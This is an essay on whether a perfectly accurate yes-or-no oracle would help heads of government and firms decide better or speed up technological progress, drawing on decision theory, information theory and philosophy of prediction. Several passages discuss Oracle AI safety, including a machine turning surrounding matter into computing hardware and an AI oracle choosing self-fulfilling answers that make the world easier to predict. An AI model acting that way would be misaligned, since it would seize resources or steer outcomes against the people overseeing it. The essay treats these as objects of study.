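# Would an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions correctly improve executive decisions or speed up technological progress?

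## The yes-or-no oracle and the claims made for it

A yes-or-no oracle is an imagined source that answers every well-posed binary question correctly and does nothing else. A question is well-posed if its terms are exact enough that one of the two answers is correct. The oracle's holder is the person or body that may put questions to it. For example, a head of government planning a labour market reform could ask whether the reform will lower unemployment. The oracle would answer "yes" or "no", without reasons, figures or advice, and the head of government would then decide whether to send the bill to parliament. The thought experiment is interesting because of the claims that an oracle would help leaders of governments and firms make better decisions and that it would speed up technological progress.

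Lukasz Strozek's essay *What would you ask an Oracle?* ends by asking the oracle to fill a sheet of paper with the most obvious things humans have not yet discovered. A yes-or-no oracle cannot do this in one reply. The user must either think of possible discoveries and ask about each, or extract the text a fragment at a time by binary search, which halves the remaining possibilities with every question.

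A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. Ten answers, for example, can distinguish at most 1,024. The answer about the reform carries a full bit only if the head of government thought "yes" and "no" equally likely beforehand. A head of government who was already 95 per cent sure of a "yes" can expect to learn about 0.29 of a bit. Even with a full bit, they would not know how far unemployment will fall, how soon, or at what cost.

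The question about the reform is also a conditional question, meaning one about what would happen if a given action were taken. An oracle that only foresees what will happen can correctly answer "Will unemployment be lower in two years?", because it also foresees whether the government will pass the reform, but its answer does not help the head of government decide whether to pass it. Answering the conditional question requires comparing two courses of events, of which at most one will happen. If the oracle replies "no" and the government drops the bill, nobody will observe what the reform would have done.

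Such answers improve decisions if they raise the average result. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the reform has a 60 per cent chance of success, which would be worth 10 billion euros to the country, and a 40 per cent chance of failure, which would cost 5 billion. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 billion euros. A government that goes by expected value passes the bill, even though the reform would fail in four cases out of ten. The oracle would identify those cases in advance, so the government could reject the bill in them. Decision theorists call the resulting rise in expected value the value of information.

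### Assumptions that change the verdict

People who discuss oracles often have different devices in mind, and the differences matter. The closest earlier statement of the subject is *What effects would an Oracle have on society?*, a question posted on a site for people who design fictional worlds. Its oracle answers only questions whose answers do not change with time. It would say whether any element beyond number 200 is stable, but not how many troops the enemy has. A chemist would gain a lot from it, but a head of government would gain very little, since the answer to the question about the reform also depends on time.

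An oracle can answer questions about the future only if there are already facts about what will happen. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), a philosophical study of choice by people who know something about the future, assumes that these facts are as fixed as facts about the past. Gallow concedes that if time branches, it is less clear in what sense anyone could have foreknowledge. Strozek raises a similar worry from physics, that the world seems to be undetermined at very small scales, and so probably at larger ones, which may leave some questions without an answer.

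Mathematics raises no such doubts, but an oracle for mathematics alone might be of little practical help. *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, mentions a system that could reliably report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and admits that its writers see no way to save the world with it. Questions about values are harder still. Strozek's oracle has no opinions of its own, although it knows what every questioner would like and dislike. He describes a charity that hands out malaria nets and, he says, drives local net makers out of business. Whether the charity does good depends on the period considered and whose losses count, and the holder has to settle both before the oracle can answer. The generous version of the thought experiment therefore lets the oracle answer questions about present facts, the future, conditionals and mathematics, and leaves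 values to the holder.

The number of questions matters as much as their subject. In *Poll ask anything to an all knowing demon edition*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a contributor imagines an infallible oracle telling him that he is making a major mistake right now, but not what it is. With no further questions he can do little except worry, but with a few dozen more he could probably identify the mistake. In another online discussion, *Asking Precise Questions*, a participant suggests getting around a one-question limit by combining a million questions into one and adding up the scores of the parts, so that the only real loss is the chance to ask follow-up questions. This works only if the oracle can give long replies, because a yes-or-no answer provides a single bit however many questions are combined.

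The oracle's usefulness also depends on its speed. An oracle that took a day to reply would be fast enough for a research programme but useless in a bank run. The generous version answers as many questions as the holder can phrase, and does so immediately.

An oracle's effects also depend on who can consult it and who hears its answers. In *What effects would an Oracle have on society?*, everyone can consult the oracle and nobody can restrict access to it. In *The Oracle's Gift*, a short story posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a medieval king puts his kingdom's all-knowing scholar under house arrest and lets only vetted visitors in. A government with a secret oracle has an advantage over its rivals that it would lose if they could consult the same oracle. Publicizing an answer can also affect the outcome it predicts. If employers hear that the oracle has said "yes" to the reform, some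 may start hiring before the law takes effect, so the answer becomes one of the causes of the figure it predicted.

The last assumption concerns badly formed questions, such as "Will the reform lower unemployment?" Here "lower" could mean lower than today or lower than it would be without the reform, and the question doesn't specify a date or a measure. The oracle in *What effects would an Oracle have on society?* answers the question the user meant, and where the user has not thought the matter through, it asks what he considers "stable". A contributor to *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* argues that nothing guarantees that an AI oracle will read a sentence as its author intended, so no question is safe until someone has verified the machine's grammar. A strict yes-or-no oracle cannot ask for clarification or guess, so it can only stay silent, and the holder learns from the silence that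 the question needs rewriting. Rewriting it takes skill and is part of a good civil servant's job, so an oracle that did it unasked would be doing some of that job.

### Four relatives of the oracle

The oldest technical relative of the yes-or-no oracle is the oracle machine of computer science, which Turing introduced in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). It is essentially an ordinary computer joined to a black box that settles any instance of one chosen problem in a single step. The problem may be one that no program can solve, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. Turing declined to describe the oracle further, except to say that it "cannot be a machine", a line quoted in the online essay *Alan Turing*. Quanta Magazine's *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* explains that these oracles reply at once and are always correct, but each takes only one type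 of question, such as whether a given number is prime. Researchers use them to compare the difficulty of problems. With some oracles, every problem whose solutions are easy to check also becomes easy to solve, while with others some of these problems provably remain hard. These comparisons don't depend on whether owning an oracle would be useful.

Decision analysts help organisations choose by writing out options, probabilities and payoffs. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows how any uncertain event will turn out, and work out the most a client should pay for the clairvoyant's answer. No real survey or forecast about the same event can be worth more than that. The clairvoyant may give a number, such as next year's oil price, so one answer can convey far more than a yes or no, which carries at most one bit.

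LessWrong's *Oracle AI* defines the proposed oracle AI as a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions, with no ability to act in the world, and credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 15*, reports that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives on its own. One reader's outline of the book, *From Superinelligence*, lists a variant that outputs only yes-or-no answers or probabilities.

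Much of the debate about Oracle AI concerns the safety of the machine itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a system able to find correct answers needs goals in order to decide how to think. LessWrong describes an extreme case, in which the machine turns all the matter around it into computing hardware to answer more accurately. The yes-or-no oracle avoids this problem because it is defined as always right and having no goals. Two of Bostrom's points still apply to it. Grace notes that people might misuse an oracle that works as intended, and according to *From Superintelligence*, an oracle may give its operator a decisive strategic advantage while offering only limited protection against the operator's own foolishness.

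The fourth relative requires less trust than the others. In *The NP genie* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a genie that answers only by pointing to ordinary evidence, which any competent person can then examine without trusting the genie further. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.) Each answer can be up to 1,000 characters long. Aaronson would ask, among other things, where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are and which new physics the technology of 2018 could confirm. If the genie produces nothing, the questioner learns that no such evidence exists.

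The comments under Aaronson's post show how much less this genie can do than a yes-or-no oracle. One reader wanted to ask for winning lottery numbers. A second wondered what evidence could convince anyone of the result before a random draw, and the first replied that buying the tickets and waiting would be evidence enough. The second reader seems right, because until the draw the buyer is simply trusting the genie. The labour-market reform presents the same problem, since probably no evidence available today would make it clear to every competent economist that unemployment will fall. The genie would therefore have nothing to offer the head of government, while the yes-or-no oracle would give an answer that had to be taken on trust. Checking also has limits. Another commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, pointed out that the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans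 that sound good to humans.

### The two arguments

No founding text brings all this together. The literature is scattered over fields that keep separate versions of the oracle for separate purposes, and the direct discussions of what a society would do with one are mostly forum threads, personal essays and fiction. *The Oracle's Gift* contains both claims in miniature. The king's advisers consult the scholar about taxation, war and relations with other kingdoms, while a merchant asks him how to make a tonic against a common and deadly disease, and later how to build machines the king could never imagine. Such texts rarely spell out their premises. Stated in full, the argument about decisions runs:

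1. The questions that matter to an executive decision have correct yes-or-no answers.
2. The holder can extract enough of these answers in the time available.
3. Correct answers raise the expected result of a decision.
4. Executives ask the right questions and act on the answers.

It follows that heads of government and of firms would decide better with the oracle than without it.

The argument depends on all four premises, which require different kinds of support. The first depends largely on logic and language, and the second on arithmetic. The third seems almost indisputable, at least for one person deciding alone. The fourth is a claim about how people in office behave. A prime minister who has promised the reform to a coalition partner may pass it even if the oracle answers "no", or may deliberately avoid asking.

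The argument about technology borrows the first two premises and adds one of its own:

1. The questions that matter to research and engineering have correct yes-or-no answers.
2. The holder can extract enough of these answers in the time available.
3. Research is held up mainly by not knowing what will work.

It follows that technology would advance faster with the oracle.

This argument is appealing because an oracle could spare researchers dead ends. A physicist could ask whether anything like a spaceship can travel faster than light. A "no" would free everyone working on the problem for other work, and a "yes" would justify the next question. *Asking Precise Questions* takes this hope to an extreme. If a box did in a minute what takes existing humans a million years, its owners would be limited only by what one expects from a million years of progress. According to a reply in the same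 discussion, the owners could ask only what they can already formalise, at least where follow-up questions are impossible. *What effects would an Oracle have on society?* leaves open whether an oracle would help or hinder progress, since people who know an answer might find the reason for it sooner or might stop looking.

Much depends on the word "mainly" in the third premise. If trials, construction and permits take up most of the time between an idea and a working product, then knowing at the outset what will work shortens only the remainder. In the first of the two endings of *The Oracle's Gift*, the merchant has the scholar's instructions and thousands of artificers to carry them out, but he still fails to build his city of the future because parts built in spring degrade by autumn and each newcomer needs years to understand the half-finished machine. The story isn't evidence about real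 engineering, but it shows how the premise could fail. One reader objected that the merchant's tonic, and other components that work on their own, would have spread through the world and raised living standards in the usual way.

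## Which questions have a correct yes-or-no answer

Both arguments depend on the premise that the questions that matter have correct yes-or-no answers. Decision analysts face a similar but smaller problem when they ask an expert for a probability, because no one can sensibly assign a probability to an undefined event. They address it with the clairvoyance test, part of the method that the engineer Ronald Howard and his colleagues developed at Stanford. The analyst imagines putting the question to a clairvoyant who knows every fact but has no opinions and can't guess what people mean. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

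"Will the reform succeed?" fails at once. The clairvoyant knows what every worker and employer will do, but not what the head of government counts as success. Suppose she says that success means lower unemployment. There are at least two measures of that, the number of people drawing benefits and the survey estimate of people looking for work, and a reform that changes who may claim benefits can push them in opposite directions. She picks the survey rate for people aged 15 to 74, seasonally adjusted. Next she needs a date, because a law that makes dismissal easier might raise unemployment in its first year and lower it in its third. She chooses the last quarter of 2029 and, since statistical offices revise their figures, the first estimate they publish. "Lower" needs a benchmark, say 6 per cent. Finally, "the reform" could mean the present bill or whatever survives the committee stage. The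 repaired question is clumsy:

> If parliament passes the bill in its present form, will the statistical office's first estimate of the seasonally adjusted unemployment rate among people aged 15 to 74 for the last quarter of 2029 be below 6 per cent?

The clairvoyant can answer this question unless the office changes its survey in the meantime, and another clause could cover that case. But a worldwide boom might bring unemployment down to 5 per cent with or without the bill, so a correct "yes" would not show that the bill helped. To find that out, the head of government has to replace the benchmark with a comparison and ask whether unemployment would be lower than if parliament rejected the bill. The test is less help with this question because it assumes that the clairvoyant knows every fact, and philosophers dispute whether there are facts about a course of events that never happens.

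### Vague questions and value questions

Some words are hard to repair in this way, or would be less useful if repaired. "Recession", "war" and "mass unemployment" have clear cases and borderline ones. A few philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that even a word like "heap" has a sharp boundary, which people cannot know. If they are right, the oracle knows where the boundary lies and can answer every vague question. The holder would then learn as much about the word "recession" as about the economy from a "yes" about a borderline case. On rival views, questions about borderline cases have no correct answer.

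The holder can avoid taking sides by adopting a rule that the oracle answers "yes" if the sentence is true on every reasonable way of making it precise, "no" if it is false on every one, and otherwise gives no answer. "Will the reform cause mass unemployment?" then gets a "no" if the unemployment rate peaks at 5 per cent and a "yes" if the reform drives it to 30. At 11 per cent the holder gets no answer and has to specify a threshold. "Reasonable" is itself vague, so the rule mostly shifts the difficulty to deciding which readings are reasonable. But the oracle can still answer in extreme cases, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about.

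Value questions have a correct answer only once someone specifies how to weigh the outcomes. Suppose policy A is the labour market reform and policy B is a wage subsidy. A would put 200,000 more people in work than B, while B would leave the poorest tenth of households 3 per cent better off than A. The clairvoyant knows both facts but still cannot say which policy is better. The holder could supply a formula, such as one point for every 10,000 jobs and five points for every 1 per cent gain in income for the poorest tenth. A then scores 20 and B scores 15, so "Does A score higher?" has a correct answer. With seven points for income instead of five, B scores higher, by 21 to 20. The formula makes the question exact, but it already contains all the judgements that people would disagree about.

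A minister could try to avoid the formula by asking what looks like a question of fact: "Would I prefer A if I knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them for a year?" The answer would be a prediction about that minister's psychology. It may depend on the order in which the facts arrive and on who is there to discuss them, and a different minister might reach a different conclusion. Moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone prefers, could let the oracle answer the original question directly. Leaving values to the oracle's holder keeps the thought experiment neutral on whether moral realists are right, but it also excludes many of the questions that politicians argue about.

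### The undetermined future

A precise question can still lack an answer if it is about a future event that is not yet settled. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, uses this point to dispute the hope that artificial intelligence will end intelligence surprises. He argues that the future is contingent, meaning that any system in a given state can produce several different future states. Social events add a feedback loop. Carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, but governments and firms adjust to one another's moves. He concludes that social and political prediction will remain less accurate than weather forecasting.

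Much of the rest of his case concerns missing evidence, which doesn't limit an oracle that is correct by definition. Before the Cuban missile crisis, a political disagreement kept American U-2 spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. The question "Are there Soviet missiles in Cuba today?" has a correct answer whatever one believes about the future. So do many other questions that an executive would pay to have answered, because they are about present facts that somebody is hiding.

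Another argument comes from chaos theory, which studies systems where small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, an error of one part in a million will make the forecast useless after about 20 days, and instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023). They report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from local climate records. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, so they conclude that nothing that obeys physical law can reliably predict a chaotic system far ahead, however intelligent it is.

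Chaos is a good argument against a machine that has to measure the world and calculate, but it is less clear that the argument applies to the yes-or-no oracle, which does neither. A chaotic system that follows deterministic laws has exactly one future, so a correct answer exists even if no physical device could find it. Chaos is a problem for the oracle only in combination with real chance at small scales, because it could then amplify chance events among atoms until they affect storms, and perhaps human decisions. How far this amplification reaches is an open question. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but they treat the path from atoms to behaviour as at least partly unsolved.

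Even if the present does not determine the future, there may already be truths about the future. If a coin lands heads tomorrow, a person who says today that it will land heads seems to have spoken truly, even though nothing today made it so. Aristotle asked whether it is already true that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and philosophers still disagree. The generous version of the thought experiment assumes that such truths exist. That assumption is compatible with Brenner's point about contingency, but the feedback loop is harder to rule out by assumption.

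A reader who finds the assumption too strong can assume instead that the oracle knows only the present, including the present chances of future events. Such an oracle would not answer "Will the reform succeed?" but would answer "Is its chance of success above one third?" One third is the break-even point for the payoffs given earlier, a gain of 10 billion euros or a loss of 5 billion, because the expected value, 10p − 5(1 − p), is positive when the chance of success p exceeds one third. The question has to specify a date for the chance, such as today, because chances change as events unfold and an undated question would fail the clairvoyance test.

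The study of chaos offers some support for this retreat. Heninger and Johnson explain that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion remain predictable even when the motion itself is unpredictable. In more complicated systems, the statistics also drift unpredictably. A reader of their essay suggested that the owner of a well-behaved oracle would ask it for plans that work without predicting the unpredictable. For example, a city might ask a yes-or-no oracle whether a flood barrier would hold against any storm as severe as the worst on record, without needing to know which storm will come.

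Still, knowing the chances is much less than knowing the outcomes. *Decision and foreknowledge* gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that costs $50 and pays out $150 if the coin lands heads, so the bettor ends up either $100 ahead or $50 behind. An oracle that knows only chances can tell him that heads has a 50 per cent chance. The bet is then worth $25 on average, and he should take it. But if the oracle knows outcomes and tells him that the coin will land tails, he should refuse. Gallow maintains that the chance of heads is still 50 per cent after the oracle has spoken, while some other philosophers think that the foreknowledge changes the chance, but they agree that the bettor should refuse.

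### Actions never taken

Conditional questions raise a further problem because the event in question may never occur. On David Lewis's 1973 account, the best known, "If parliament had rejected the bill, unemployment would have been higher" is true if unemployment is higher in the possible worlds that are most like ours except that parliament rejects the bill. The oracle's holder would still need to specify how the bill fails, since the economy after a one-vote defeat caused by a member missing a train would differ from the economy after a defeat that followed a month of strikes.

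Even a fully specified conditional may have no correct answer. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" seems plainly true, because taking the bet would not have affected the coin. Gallow concludes from such cases that when we imagine a different choice, we should hold fixed whatever does not causally depend on that choice. Now suppose the coin is never tossed. There is then no result to hold fixed, and if coin tosses are truly random, it is hard to see what could make "If you had tossed it, it would have landed heads" true.

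The labour market reform combines the two cases. Next year's weather in the grain-exporting countries will presumably be the same whether or not parliament passes the bill, so the oracle can use the actual weather when it answers questions about the option parliament rejects. The hiring decisions that employers would have made under that option are more like coins that nobody tossed, but large numbers of chance events tend to average out. If 10,000 employers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of taking on a worker, between 4,850 and 5,150 would almost always do so. The oracle could then say with near certainty that more than 4,000 would have hired, though not whether a particular bakery would have. Real employers watch one another and respond to the same news, so their decisions are not independent and the average is less certain than in this example.

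The holder can again ask about chances, for example, "Would unemployment be more likely to fall below 6 per cent if parliament passed the bill than if it rejected it?" Alternatively, the thought experiment can stipulate that every conditional has a correct answer. This assumes more than the stipulation about the future does, because events eventually make a prediction true or false, but nothing that happens determines how an untossed coin would have landed.

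### Answers that change their own truth

So far, the oracle's answers have not affected the events they predict. Brenner's feedback loop matters once somebody hears them. A head of government who is determined to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts might ask, "Will I sign the bill?" She will veto the bill if the oracle answers "yes" and sign it if the oracle answers "no", so hearing either answer would lead her to make it false. This would be true even if the universe were deterministic and the oracle knew her character perfectly. The oracle can only stay silent or tell somebody else. If it gives an adviser a "yes" in a sealed envelope and she signs without hearing an answer, the adviser's answer is correct, but it would have been false if anyone had told her.

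Sensible policies often let the answer to a question change the outcome it predicts, which can leave the question with no correct answer. Suppose a finance ministry asks "Will there be a bank run this month?" and will guarantee all deposits if the answer is "yes" but do nothing if it is "no". If the guarantee would prevent a run that would otherwise happen, neither answer is correct. The ministry can fix this by asking "If we do nothing, will there be a run?" The correct answer is then "yes", and it remains correct even after the guarantee prevents the run.

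In 1954 two papers examined whether a forecaster could allow for such reactions in advance. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, considered economic quantities such as prices. *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, by Herbert Simon, considered polls. In Simon's example, a pollster publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Some voters then switch to the likely winner and others to the likely loser, which changes the result. If x is the published share and f(x) is the share that results from publishing it, the forecast is correct when f(x) = x.

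Simon's argument assumes that f is continuous, meaning that a very small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The forecast and the result both lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100. As x rises from 0 to 100, the difference f(x) − x therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some value of x. If the pollster publishes that value, the forecast comes true with everybody's reactions included. Mathematicians call this value a fixed point, and a theorem of Brouwer's extends the argument to forecasts of many quantities at once. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that if a forecaster can predict such a quantity correctly in private, and knows how people react to forecasts, then a correct public forecast is possible too.

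Suppose the government spends more on job creation the higher the unemployment forecast, and that publishing a forecast of x per cent leads to actual unemployment of 9 − x/2 per cent. A forecast of 8 per cent leads to 5 per cent unemployment, and a forecast of 4 per cent leads to 7 per cent. A forecast of 6 per cent leads to 6 per cent, so it is correct. The reasoning fails if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in the reaction. If a law released emergency funds whenever the forecast exceeded 6 per cent, and unemployment was 5 per cent with the funds and 7 per cent without them, every published forecast would be wrong.

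A bare yes or no is always in this position, because there is nothing between the two answers for the argument to pass through. For an event that depends at most on which answer people hear, there are only four possibilities:

| After "yes", the event | After "no", the event | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| happens | happens | "yes" |
| does not happen | does not happen | "no" |
| happens | does not happen | both |
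| does not happen | happens | neither |

The theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker does not cover such cases. As Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now*, it assumes that making the observation does not affect the events on which success depends. But a holder who wants to publish a forecast can recover the 1954 result by asking conditional questions in private. In the example above, the oracle answers "no" to "If we published a forecast of 8 per cent, would unemployment turn out higher than that?" and "yes" to the same question about 4 per cent. Further questions narrow the forecast to 6 per cent. This works as long as reactions are continuous and the answers stay secret until the government publishes its figure.

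In the row of the table with two correct answers, both answers are self-fulfilling. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which makes either prediction come true. Rubi and Johannes worry that an AI system might choose whichever answer makes the world easier to predict. An imagined oracle with no goals would not do that, but the definition "always answers correctly" does not determine which of the two answers it gives. Something else has to, and that would also determine whether the market rises or falls.

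One way to fill the gap is to have the oracle answer as if nobody would hear the answer. AI researchers call such a system a counterfactual oracle. A question about the stock market then has at most one correct answer, but that answer describes a world in which investors haven't read it, and it may be false once they have. Rubi and Johannes add that this method fails when there are several oracles. They imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's, so self-fulfilling answers can return. Two rival governments with an oracle each would have the same problem.

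### True answers about one's own success

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) gives the most puzzling case, in which someone asks an exact question, gets a true answer and still does worse for having asked. The New York Yankees beat the Boston Red Sox in 90 per cent of their games, and a bettor must choose one of two bets on each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
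| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Without an oracle, betting on the Yankees is clearly better, because its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 dollars, while that of betting on the Red Sox is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7 dollars.

Now suppose that before each game a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win her bet. If she hears "yes", she reasons that a winning bet pays $1 on the Yankees and $2 on the Red Sox. If she hears "no", she reasons that a losing bet costs $2 on the Yankees and $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox seem the better bet either way, so she backs them every time. The predictor correctly tells her in nine games out of ten that she will lose. She loses 70 cents a game on average, whereas she would have gained 70 cents a game by ignoring the predictor and backing the Yankees.

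Her reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the results are likely to be given that one performs them. She treats "I will win" as settled while she compares the two teams, although switching her bet would turn a winning bet into a losing one. She would do better to ignore the announcements, but Arntzenius points out that evidential theory doesn't let her. Causal decision theory instead ranks actions by what they would bring about. A causal bettor who thinks in terms of which team wins sticks with the Yankees and makes his 70 cents, provided, as Arntzenius stipulates, that he has no opinion yet about which bet he will place. If he had one, he could combine it with the predictor's answer to work out which team was going to win.

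A causal bettor can make a similar mistake without a predictor if he thinks in terms of whether his bet wins. Betting on the Red Sox then looks better in both cases, because it pays $2 instead of $1 if he wins and loses him $1 instead of $2 if he loses. Arntzenius argues that this bettor has divided up the possibilities badly. How he bets strongly affects whether his bet wins, even though it has no effect on which team wins.

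Philosophers disagree about what the case with the predictor proves. Arntzenius uses it to answer a standard taunt against causal decision theory, that followers of the evidential theory end up richer. They do in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put money in a box only for people it expected to leave a second, smaller prize alone, but they end up poorer when betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox. Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, replies that we should judge a choice by what the chooser could foresee on her evidence at the time. A bettor who knows that she will win can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. Schwarz (2021), in *Why ain'cha rich?*, objects that this judges the evidential theory by its own standard. He prefers to compare people who face the same facts outside their control, but he admits that he can't justify this without begging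 the question either, and concludes that arguments about who ends up richer always beg the question.

Chris Leong argues in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds* that the bettor misreads the oracle's answer, which has to be true only in the world that actually comes about. If the Yankees are going to win and she would back them on hearing "yes", the oracle can truthfully say "yes", but that doesn't tell her what would happen if she backed the Red Sox. He also notes that neither answer would be true if the Yankees were going to win and the bettor would back the Red Sox when told she would win and the Yankees when told she would lose. In the comments, one reader replied that the 90 per cent record and the oracle contradict each other if the bettor is free to choose. Another asked why the oracle was predicting whether she would win her bet when it could say who would win the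 game.

The second reader's remark is the useful one for someone with the oracle, who can act on it without waiting for philosophers to agree. Her bet cannot influence the answer to "Will the Yankees win?" If she knew the true answer, she would back the right team every time and make an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 dollars a game.

Executives will often be tempted to ask the other kind of question. In a problem that Gallow discusses, a pauper must go into battle. He has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it, but the armour would cost his life's savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. This answer may be true only because he is going to buy the armour, so he would be mistaken to infer that he can safely go without it. A prime minister who cancels her campaign because the oracle says she will win the next election makes the same mistake.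 She should have asked whether she would win if she stopped campaigning.

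## How much can be learned one bit at a time

The parlour game of twenty questions suggests that an oracle could tell us a lot even if it could only say "yes" or "no", and couldn't talk for an hour or draft a bill as a good adviser can. One player thinks of something, and the others try to identify it by asking at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Polish television dropped its version after two mathematicians worked out how to find almost any word by asking where it came in alphabetical order. Each answer roughly halved the number of words left.

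With k yes-or-no answers, a questioner can distinguish at most 2^k cases. Twenty answers can distinguish 1,048,576 cases, and 17 are enough to identify any word in a dictionary of 100,000. No choice of questions can beat this limit, because if there were more words than possible sequences of answers, at least two words would get the same answers and the questioner could not tell them apart.

A questioner who knows that some cases are more likely than others can use fewer questions on average. Suppose one of four officials leaked a document, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Halving the group with each question always takes two questions. Asking about the officials one at a time, from most to least likely, takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, for an average of 1.75. This average equals the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how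 many bits of information the questioner lacks at the start. No strategy can average fewer questions than the entropy, and the best strategy always averages within one question of it.

The best strategy may involve awkward questions, such as whether the culprit is on some arbitrary list of 400 names. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, proved that the questioner can avoid them when the cases have a natural order, as dates and prices do. Asking only "Is it less than c?" and "Is it exactly c?" keeps the average number of questions within one of the entropy. With "less than" alone, the guarantee is within two. If a ministry is 98 per cent sure that a strike will begin on Tuesday, "Will it begin on Tuesday?" will nearly always settle the matter. If it could ask only whether the strike will begin before a given day, it would need one question to rule out the earlier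 days and another to rule out the later ones.

### Choosing from a list

Suppose a finance ministry has drawn up 1,024 possible budgets and wants the best one. It could ask the oracle which of the first two is better, compare the winner with the third, and so on. Each question eliminates one budget, so this takes 1,023 questions, or nearly three hours at ten seconds each. It could instead ask "Is the best one in the first half of the list?", discard the half the answer rules out, and repeat until one budget is left. That takes 10 questions, or 100 seconds.

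Both methods use one-bit answers, but the first asks about things the ministry hardly needs to know. If each of the 1,024 budgets is equally likely to be the best, the ministry needs 10 bits of information to identify it. Comparing the first two budgets provides only about 0.002 of a bit towards this, because the best budget is probably neither of them. Asking whether the best budget is in a given half provides a full bit.

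The faster method would not work with human advisers, because they would have to examine every budget to know which half contains the best one. It also requires an exact ranking. If two budgets tie for first place, there is no single best budget, so the ministry has to ask whether the first half contains a budget at least as good as every other.

Halving also finds the best value of a number. The travelling salesman problem asks for the cheapest route through a list of cities. Suppose the traveller can only ask, "Is there a route that costs at most b?" If the lowest cost is a whole number of euros below a billion, halving the range finds it in 30 questions. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) points out that raising b from zero one step at a time is a poor method, because the cost may be enormous. Once the traveller knows the lowest cost, they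 still have to find the route.

### Extracting a text that nobody has written

A list contains only what somebody thought to put on it, but an oracle can also help its holder find a text that nobody has written, such as a description of the route or a plan for a reform. Computers usually store each character of English text as eight bits, so a text of 1,000 characters is a string of 8,000 zeros and ones. There are 2^8000 such strings, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so no one could list them all.

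The holder can find a text one bit at a time by first fixing a property P that it must have. The holder then asks whether any string of at most n bits has P, treating shorter texts as if blanks filled the remaining space. If the answer is "no", no such string exists. If it is "yes", the holder asks whether one of these strings begins with 0. A "no" means that they all begin with 1, so either answer supplies a first digit. The holder keeps that digit, asks about the second in the same way, and continues to the end.

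Here is a four-bit example. A labour market bill can contain easier dismissal, a wage subsidy, a training scheme and higher unemployment benefits. Four digits, in that order, describe each version of the bill, with a 1 for a measure it includes and a 0 for one it leaves out. The coalition parties will accept any version that meets four conditions:

1. It includes easier dismissal or the wage subsidy, or both.
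2. It includes the wage subsidy only if it also includes the training scheme.
3. It includes easier dismissal only if it also includes higher benefits.
4. It does not include both the training scheme and higher benefits.

P is the property of meeting all four. The head of government asks five questions:

| Is there a version with P... | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| of any kind? | yes | the search can begin |
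| that begins with 0? | yes | first digit 0 |
| that begins with 00? | no, because of condition 1 | second digit 1 |
| that begins with 010? | no, because of condition 2 | third digit 1 |
| that begins with 0110? | yes | fourth digit 0 |

The bill should therefore contain only the wage subsidy and the training scheme. One other version, 1001, also has P. The method found 0110 because it tries 0 before 1 and so always returns the first solution in numerical order. To find 1001, the head of government could add "is not 0110" to P and start again.

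Each question has to repeat the digits already found. Suppose she asked separately, for each of the four places, whether some version with P has a 0 there. The oracle would answer "yes" every time, because each place holds a 0 in one of the two solutions. She would end up with 0000, an empty bill, which fails the first condition.

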